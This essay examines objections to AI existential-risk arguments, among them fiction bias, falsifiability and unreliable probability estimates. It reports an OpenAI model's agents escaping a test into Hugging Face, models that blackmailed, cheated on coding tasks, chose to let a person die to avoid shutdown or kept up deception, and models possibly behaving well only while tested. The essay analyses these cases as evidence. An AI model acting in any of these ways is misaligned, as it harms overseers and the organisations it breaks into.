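| Nobody understands the genius | Humans cannot follow the system's reasoning, so a human veto only does damage | Great thinkers can often explain themselves, and a superhuman AI should be able to |

Lee also argues against each convention on grounds unrelated to films. On the sudden turning point, he counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models where the company had used earlier AI models to filter or produce training data. Over the same period, the number of people Meta credited rose from about 170 to 736, so the work needed more people even as AI did more of it. Lee expected that AI might write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, but he saw no reason why this would cause a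 sudden jump.

These are claims about how AI will develop, so events can test them. Lee imagined a chatbot for scientists that suggests hacking somebody else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and he saw no reason to give it the power to do so. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Ball relays the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. The model therefore had the kind of power Lee described, although nobody had decided to give it that power.

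The episode also counts against Lee's picture of separate copies that keep one another in check. An independent report described the model's agents, copies that act on their own over many steps, as "coordinators" and "recruiters". Ball objects that this office vocabulary hides the company's responsibility, but the agents were cooperating, whatever one calls them. But Mitchell says the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention, which fits Lee's expectation that people will be able to intervene.

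A scenario can lack most of these conventions and still end badly. Lee acknowledges that Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, two writers on AI risk, imagine billions of AI systems gradually becoming richer and more powerful than humans, with no sudden leap or single machine ruler. Lee suspects that they too are thinking of AI systems as people, but much of this disagreement is about economics. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems free to act will outcompete systems that wait for human approval. Lee replies that humans can stay in charge, as a passenger chooses the destination while the car steers. A reader objected in a comment on the article that a company or army with humans in charge would lose to one without them. Whether it would lose depends on how much human approval slows things down and how often it prevents a serious mistake.

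### Stories as evidence

Writers who take AI risk seriously had warned against reasoning from fiction well before Lee. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described a "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. Most of what people see and read about the future is entertainment, so the entertaining possibilities become familiar and start to feel realistic. Few films show humanity going extinct without warning and with nobody to take its place, because that would be dull to watch. Bostrom thought such an extinction might still be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat.

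Bostrom's correction is to give dramatic scenarios less credence and boring ones more. That should lower the estimated probability of a war against robot armies, but it might raise the estimate for a slow loss of control that nobody notices until it is irreversible. He thought the correction could even raise the total estimate for existential risk, since many ways humanity could end have no hero and hardly any plot. The science-fiction objection assumes that distrusting stories always lowers the estimate of danger.

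Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a related mistake in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, reproduced on Read the Sequences. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They used the stories as if they were historical cases, though they did not believe they were prophecies. "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" makes as much sense, he wrote, as asking whether it led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. He caught himself doing the same thing when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by explaining that the man had lost most of his hardware.

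Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a storyteller cannot write "I don't know". A forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each, whereas a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 percent. (The details that bring a story to life can also make it feel more probable than it is.)

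Yudkowsky then asks how anyone came to consider the story in the first place. He measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one possibility from 2^100 takes 100 bits. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped almost all of that work, because a scriptwriter chose the scenario and they are only deciding whether it will happen. If they refute it, they learn almost nothing about the other possibilities.

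Sceptics make this mistake as well as believers. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls the fear that "the robots" are coming an "anthropomorphic conceit" from Hollywood blockbusters. This is a good answer to somebody who expects machines to resent humans, but if it is meant to cover all loss of control, it treats the Hollywood version as the whole claim.

### When a prediction sounds absurd

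Some people reject the danger as too strange to believe, without discussing the idea's history or its plot. The essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* calls true AI "utterly implausible". In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months listening to Silicon Valley's pessimists for a book. They did not convince him, and he came to think that their rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to a kind of madness. He also notes that Bostrom's paper-clip machine was deliberately absurd. Bostrom chose a trivial goal to show that a catastrophe would not require malice, so the goal's absurdity is not an objection to his argument.

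Sometimes people who call the idea absurd mean that it is far off. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* contrasts Hollywood's "dark vision" with the AI of its day, when it was news that the makers of the game-playing program AlphaGo had taught software to navigate the London Underground. That gap was real at the time, and readers could check it.

The most popular historical reply comes from nuclear physics. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Dafoe and Russell point out that less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit more atoms. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before.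 In August 1945, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

Rutherford based his view on the methods physicists knew in 1933, which consumed far more energy than they released. He was right about those methods but wrong to expect that nobody would find another.

Wells also wrote about a time machine (1895), a man who makes himself invisible (1897), an invasion from Mars (1898) and a material that blocks gravity (1901). None of these has come about. A sceptic can cite them as easily as a worried person can cite the bombs, but hand-picked examples don't show how often absurd-sounding predictions come true. To find that out, someone would have to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out, sort them by how absurd they seemed at the time, and count the successes in each group. Rutherford's remark shows that an expert's ridicule can be mistaken, so ridicule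 doesn't prove a prediction false, but this one case doesn't show that ridicule is usually mistaken.

MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* explains that intuition is unreliable here because people who do not know how a technology works cannot tell what it is unable to do. If Isaac Newton were shown an iPhone, he would not know that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether a device that makes light without fire could also turn lead into gold. People may likewise reject something feasible or credit a future AI with powers that no machine could have.

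### How much the resemblance should count

A likelihood ratio measures how far evidence should move an estimate. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has done the counting needed for real ones.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions will come true, so each starts with a 5 percent probability. Suppose also that 90 percent of the true predictions and 80 percent of the false ones have appeared in fiction. Then 45 true predictions and 760 false ones have a fictional precedent. Finally, suppose that 20 percent of the true predictions and 60 percent of the false ones have a dramatic plot.

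| Feature of the prediction | True ones with it | False ones with it | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in fiction | 45 | 760 | 1.125 | 45 out of 805, about 5.6% |
| Has a dramatic plot | 10 | 570 | 0.33 | 10 out of 580, about 1.7% |

With these numbers, a prediction's appearance in fiction raises its probability slightly but is almost no evidence, because fiction covers so much that most predictions have a precedent somewhere. A dramatic plot cuts the probability by about two thirds, so Lee's complaint can be a much stronger objection than the bare remark "that's science fiction".

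People who start with different estimates will still differ after seeing the same evidence. Someone who started at 50 percent would fall to 25 percent on learning of the dramatic plot, and would still have good reason to worry. Someone whose estimate of 5 percent already reflects distrust of dramatic stories has no reason to lower it to 1.7 percent, because that would apply the same correction twice.

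The figure to dispute is the 20 percent. The end of humanity would be dramatic however it happened, so a dramatic outcome is weak evidence for or against a prediction. A scenario deserves the lower estimate if it includes features a scriptwriter would add, such as a lone villain or a single decisive night, but the general claim that people could lose control of AI includes neither.

### Stories in the training data

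Fiction may also influence what AI systems do. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, including stories about hostile machines, and a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

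The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most material about AI, along with passages about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film plots.

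Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written artificial documents to match 2,671 of these situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether the effects would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

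| What the model had read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI did change their answers. The extra bad examples had a modest effect, but it vanished on the held-back questions. After the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, the model with the extra bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later. Other versions of the experiment, which added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, did produce a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The benefit of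 the good examples survived the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples made 9 percent misaligned choices, against 34 percent for the ordinary one.

Choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world. Tice and colleagues also could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Their filter removed safety research and journalism as well as novels, so the main comparison tests the influence of writing about AI in general and cannot show how much fiction alone contributes.

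If larger models learn in the same way, a sceptic can fairly argue that an AI system that lies or resists shutdown in a test may be repeating a pattern from its training text. The test would then be weaker evidence that almost any goal would lead a capable system to behave that way. But a model that breaks into a computer because machines do that in stories has still broken in, so the fictional origin would be part of the danger's cause and not only a reason for doubt.

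It would also suggest adding examples of good behaviour as a remedy. Doing so helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and it lowered the models' average performance on standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. This result also matters to people who warn about AI, because models are trained on their papers and scenarios as well as on novels.

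## "It is speculation": evidence, falsifiability and probabilities without data

People who call AI existential risk speculation may mean that there is no evidence for it, that nobody could ever test it, or that the probabilities people give have no basis. One of these complaints can be right when another is wrong. The claim that oil lies under a village can be tested by drilling, even if there is no evidence yet either way. A knocking noise is evidence that something is wrong with an engine, though few drivers could give the probability of a breakdown. Similarly, the probabilities given for AI existential risk could be guesses even if there is evidence for the risk.

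### Andreessen's two arguments

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the fear of AI a moral panic. His first argument against the idea that AI will kill everyone is about what AI is:

1. Living things have goals because evolution prepared them to fight for survival.
2. AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It is not alive and won't come alive.
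3. Something that is not alive has no goals and wants nothing.
4. Therefore AI will never decide to kill humanity, and to fear that it will is a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is not alive. Andreessen cannot assume in his second premise that people will keep control of it, because that is the question at issue. The third premise may be true of felt desires, but the argument for loss of control uses "goals" in a thinner sense, and the premise is false in that sense because even a chess program has such goals.

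The first premise contains a better objection. Animals fight over territory because the ancestors that fought had more offspring. No such contest shaped language models, so it is fair to ask why one would be hostile. One answer is Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which takes resources from people without hostility. Experiments can test whether real systems behave that way.

The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor of infinite compassion a few pages before he insists that AI is only code. If "compassionate" can describe how a program behaves, "hostile" can too.

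Andreessen's second argument is about science. He asks what hypothesis the worried people would test, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. In his view, they mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!" With the unstated premise filled in, the argument runs:

1. A position without a test, a falsifying result or a warning sign is unscientific.
2. The people who fear AI have mostly offered none of these.
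3. Measures as drastic as a ban on AI development, or air strikes on data centres, need a scientific basis.
4. Therefore nobody should take such measures because of this fear.

This conclusion is about what to do, and the danger could still be real, since an untested claim can be true. The second premise is about what people have said and written, so readers can check it. Andreessen's questions are good, and he should answer them too. If he would accept only signs of life as evidence that an AI system had a goal, nothing the system did could prove him wrong.

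### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a much fuller case than Andreessen that the argument for AI doom fails this test. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by acknowledging that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

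Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training methods like today's will produce AI systems with preferences very different from human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues looked for evidence in the chapter that should establish this and found an 800-word dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real models. They ask that the theory also predict something about earlier and weaker systems, because otherwise no observation could count against it until it was too late. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

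In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, produced antisemitic abuse and flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and distinctly human, so they are better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. That is a good answer to the claim that AI drives are alien, but it is less effective against the general argument, which requires only goals that the makers did not intend. One reader commented on the essay that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

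The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never appeared in the training data, and they rarely catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so friendliness reveals little about the models' goals. Barnett and colleagues object that anyone could say this about any behaviour. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the suspicion is absurd without specific evidence.

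The comparison leaves out that people have long experience of colleagues, almost none of whom poison anyone, and that nobody trained the colleague to bake. If an employer dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be poor evidence of kindness. But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot ignore a model's good behaviour altogether. If catching a model in a plot would be evidence of hidden aims, then looking for a plot and finding none must be evidence against such aims, even if it is weak.

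An invented example shows how weak it could be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful aim, and a test flags 30 percent of those models and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| Test result | Models with a hidden aim | Harmless models | Probability of a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 40 | 60 out of 100, or 60% |
| No alarm | 140 | 760 | 140 out of 900, about 16% |

The probability starts at 20 percent. A clean result lowers it to about 16 percent, and an alarm raises it to 60 percent. But if models can recognise the test and behave well until it ends, the test might expose only 5 percent of hidden aims. It would then raise alarms about harmful and harmless models equally often, and neither result would change the probability. How reassuring good behaviour is therefore depends on whether models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers can investigate.

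### Evolution, training and second chances

Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but nobody could easily have predicted that they would enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally unpredictable preferences in AI.

Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can only change an animal's genes, which don't contain what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think it resembles human learning more than natural selection. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

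A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues defended the comparison with evolution, arguing that humans stopped having as many children as possible only once they were capable enough to get what they enjoyed in other ways. An AI system's goals might likewise diverge from its training only at high levels of ability. Experiments on today's models can test how far training carries over to new situations, but not whether the result would hold for a superintelligence. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, models trained on accounts of AI behaving well also made better choices in situations those accounts did not cover. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view, at least for small models answering written questions.

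The other main dispute is whether engineers will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must solve the problem while AI is weak, because the solution has to work the first time a system is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between weak and strong AI. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, and that people will notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. In their view, this is how OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

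Yudkowsky and Soares compare a slow transition to raising enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. The analogy illustrates a limit of trial and error, which works only if faults become visible while people can still repair them. This is true of a car with a bad brake, but it would not be true of an AI system that behaved well until people could no longer overrule it. Barnett and colleagues' evidence that trial and error has worked so far cannot rule out such a system.

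### Testing the premises of an unrepeatable catastrophe

Nobody can run an experiment on the end of humanity, but scientists can test the parts of some arguments about it without seeing the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain how this works for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, so scientists can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

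The case for AI risk also has parts that people can test, though some of its defenders resist the demand for evidence. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay wrote that if the risk follows logically, it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence. He would be right if everyone accepted the premises, but some of them concern what training does to a model and whether people can correct it, and logic alone can't settle those questions.

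A prediction is better evidence for a theory if someone made it before the results came in. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Bostrom published his argument about self-preservation and resources in 2014, long before chatbots could try to preserve themselves or acquire resources. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that within a year an AI swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

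| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it | Did the worried side predict it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training can produce goals that developers did not intend | Systems keep breaking instructions or cheating their scoring after attempts to train this out | Such failures disappear and stay gone in unfamiliar situations | Yes, in general terms (Wiener) |
| Capable systems protect their goals and gather power | Systems avoid shutdown or collect access their tasks do not require, without prompting | Systems with real opportunities to do this consistently leave them alone | Yes, but without saying how capable a system must be (Bostrom) |
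| Repairs that work on weak systems fail on strong ones | A system passes its tests, then misbehaves once it has more power | Systems able to resist correction go on accepting it | Yes, but mainly about systems too powerful to test safely (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| AI could overpower society | Agents hold on to computers or money while companies and governments try to remove them | Increasingly capable agents escape, and people quickly stop them every time | Amodei gave a date for a related ability |

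Barnett and colleagues' charge is most justified for the third premise. If a theory predicts that the decisive failure will come only once no one can test for it, years of successful repairs barely count against the theory. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee how easy it would be to make today's models behave in a friendly way, and of then declaring their theory compatible with this result. The theory's supporters can answer this only by stating, before the next generation of models arrives, which results would surprise them.

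The same demand applies to Barnett and colleagues, who expect people to notice and correct problems while AI is still in the middle stage. They should become less confident if the same dangerous failure keeps coming back after repairs, or if developers repeatedly learn of it from the people it has harmed.

### What tests and incidents support

Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes. The anonymous blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting past deaths does not help, because it would probably give a very low probability of extinction that applies only to current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

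"Little evidence" is more accurate than "no evidence", because several tests and incidents support individual premises of the argument. The first two in the table come from Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix and the next two from Lohn.

| Observation | Premise it supports | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| A model regularly cheated on coding tasks | Training can produce behaviour that developers do not want | Any goal that outlasts the task |
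| In an invented scenario, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves | A system may act against people to avoid shutdown | How often this would happen in ordinary use |
| Models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time | A model's deception can persist | When a model would begin to deceive, and how society would respond |
| Models advocated tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises | AI advice could make a war worse | Whether leaders would follow the advice |
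| AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Agents can get out of a test and into another organisation's computers without anyone intending it | Lasting goals, and the power to withstand people who try to stop them |

The nuclear simulations have little to do with loss of control. A model that gives reckless advice might have no goal of its own, and someone would still have to act on that advice to cause a disaster. Lohn also notes that the study modelled a world with two rival powers around 1958–1962, which was simpler than today's.

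Invented scenarios are weaker evidence than they first appear, because researchers may construct them to give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The model might also be repeating a story from its training data. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay complains that critics dismiss such demonstrations as toys, although researchers meant only to show that the behaviour was plausible. The complaint is fair as long as nobody treats the result as an estimate of how often models would misbehave.

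The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because the victim was a real company. It happened eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, and it is what they should expect in the middle stage, when AI agents can sometimes escape control. A defender of trial and error can say that developers will learn from OpenAI's two mistakes, the disabled safeguards and the open route to the internet. A worried reader can answer that a leading company made both mistakes during a test it was supposed to be monitoring.

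None of this shows that a system has a durable goal. To show that, researchers would have to find a model that pursues the same unwanted outcome in unrelated tasks and still does so after they try to train it out. The agents in the July incident pursued a goal for the length of a test. A goal that brief can still lead to serious damage, but a plan to take power from humanity would probably need to last longer.

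One break-in also doesn't show that AI could overpower a society. The agents got past one organisation's defences, but to keep control of anything important they would have had to withstand security teams, police, governments and the people who can cut off their electricity. Mitchell judged that OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had been paying attention, which suggests that they were far from able to do this.

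How much the evidence should change someone's mind therefore depends on which premise they doubted. Anyone who thought that AI would never do serious unintended things should now reconsider. Someone who already accepted that it would, but doubted that machines could defeat organised human resistance, has learned much less. This may be why the two sides can agree about the present and still disagree about the danger. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from a popular podcast and found that the two sides rarely differ over current facts.

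### Why the numbers may have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. A different choice of past accidents might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent, which is good enough for selling insurance. Forecasters of AI risk have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

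A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists partly do this for asteroids, which obey known physical laws, but nobody has comparable laws for technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the forecasting tournament they consider the best of its kind, the high end of one expert group's estimates of the probability of extinction was at least 100 times the low end of another's.

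People usually trust a forecaster because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could reveal who exaggerates very small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never reports less than 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold.

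The honest forecaster is better, but only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and the two forecasters' scores differ very little even on those. A logarithmic score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, the average difference between the two is roughly 0.01 squared, or one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves individual scores by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

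The calculation undermines small estimates most, because the number of forecasts needed grows as one divided by the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster ever gives. For someone who never went below 20 percent, the same formula gives several hundred forecasts, which an active forecaster could make. A good record therefore offers some protection against habitual exaggeration on that scale, but not against a forecaster who is accurate about elections and exaggerates only about AI.

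Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer reporting the upper end of her range.

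They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and object only to its use in public policy, because governments owe people an explanation when restricting their freedom, and a forecaster's hunch is not one. They would accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the outcome is clear. Participants on one forecasting site gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams.

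Bareis and colleagues found a similar faith in numbers when they reviewed 81 papers selected from a September 2024 search of two academic databases. Many of the papers calculate dates or probabilities for events nobody has observed. One estimates that language agents can reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. Another proposes 5 percent as an acceptable level of risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses seem objective and make their authors look like experts on the future. They add that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on.

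This is a substantive criticism of the papers, but the review covers only part of the debate. It deliberately excludes books, blogs and unreviewed papers, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the discussion, and its search predates the incidents of 2026. Bareis and colleagues also go further than their evidence allows when they describe AI futures as impossible to prove or disprove. That may be true of a complete story about the year 2100, but it isn't true of every assumption in the story.

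Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He told Georgia Tech, his university, that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political implications. This is a reason to trust their estimates less, and it applies equally to the computer scientists who put the risk near zero.

### Véliz on prophecy

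Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the complaint about numbers during the September 2026 dispute. In her book *Prophecy*, she contrasts nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, with a larger study that put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. She concludes that predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless", and that we therefore learn little about the world from them.

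The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because they cover different outcomes and one period is a century longer. Véliz adds that the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. That is a reasonable opinion, but someone who was really clueless could not hold it. She evidently thinks some considerations make a low risk more likely, and a worried reader would want to examine them.

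Véliz told The Irish Times that attention to these forecasts makes the world more dangerous. Frightened people may become paralysed, or give more power to undeserving people who promise safety. She may be right, but this is a reason not to publicise the forecasts and doesn't show that they are inaccurate.

### The estimate inside a decision

The usual reply to all these critics is that people still estimate a risk when they refuse to name a number. A doctoral researcher who commented on Marcus's newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only because people will accept larger sacrifices to reduce a larger risk, so one should begin by asking what probability would change a decision.

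Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 billion dollars and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do 1,000 billion dollars of damage. The rule pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent of 1,000 billion is 1 billion. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is therefore acting as if the probability were lower than that, and one that adopts it is acting as if it were higher, even if neither states a figure.

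Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they deny that estimates of existential risk from AI are reliable enough to base policy on. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and people can have one about anything. This doesn't answer their objection, because someone can have a degree of belief without any good reason for it.

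Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to the point about hidden estimates, which is to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A government could then act without knowing whether the risk was 0.01 percent or 10 percent. This approach works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. It doesn't work for a pause in AI development, which is expensive if the danger is small and may be essential if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident of this if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim.

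Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides: a single p(doom) does not specify what precautions people will take. A government deciding on a safety measure needs to know how much the measure would reduce the risk. Analysts can estimate how the climate would change if nobody tried to cut emissions, but AI has no such clear baseline, because companies also work on control to make their products useful. Two people could therefore give 5 percent and 30 percent only because one expects much more safety work than the other.

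Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, proposes reporting ignorance separately instead of folding it into a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. From those three sides, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

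Applied to AI, the method divides a person's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows that two experts can both say 25 percent and mean very different things:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
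| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |

The first expert claims to know a great deal and considers catastrophe unlikely. The second knows almost nothing. Her estimate is 25 percent because the little evidence she has is three to one against catastrophe, and new evidence could move it to almost any number. Her "plausibility" for catastrophe is as high as 0.997 only because she has hardly any evidence against it.

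The three parts are still judgements, and an expert can misjudge her own ignorance as easily as a probability. But the method makes it harder to present a guess as a measurement or to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. Lohn suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

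## "It rests on many assumptions": how the probabilities multiply

People who complain about stacked assumptions are right that a story made of fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, even if every number in the forecast has a solid basis. This is because the probabilities of the steps multiply.

### The chain rule

A conjunction is a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. The chain rule gives its probability. For three parts, it is:

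P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A is true. Suppose that on 20 of 100 winter mornings the first flight from an airport leaves late. On 18 of those 20 mornings the second flight is also late, because the same snow delays both. On 9 of those 18 the third is late as well. The three probabilities are 20, 90 and 50 percent, and they multiply to 9 percent, which matches the 9 mornings out of 100 when all three flights are late.

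Adding a condition never increases the number of mornings that meet all the conditions, so a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. If the third flight is late on only 10 mornings, all three flights can't be late on more than 10.

The calculation must use conditional probabilities. Both flights are late on 18 percent of mornings. If the second flight is also late on 20 mornings overall, multiplying 20 percent by 20 percent gives only 4 percent, because it ignores the delays' common cause.

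The probability that every step in an argument holds falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If each step has a probability of 80 percent, the probability that all of them hold is 26 percent for six steps and 11 percent for ten. A listener who finds every step plausible can easily miss how low the combined probability is.

### Why detailed scenarios persuade

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable,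 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave 75 others the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake on a similar question. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the extra detail makes the description fit her better. When they left out her personality and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

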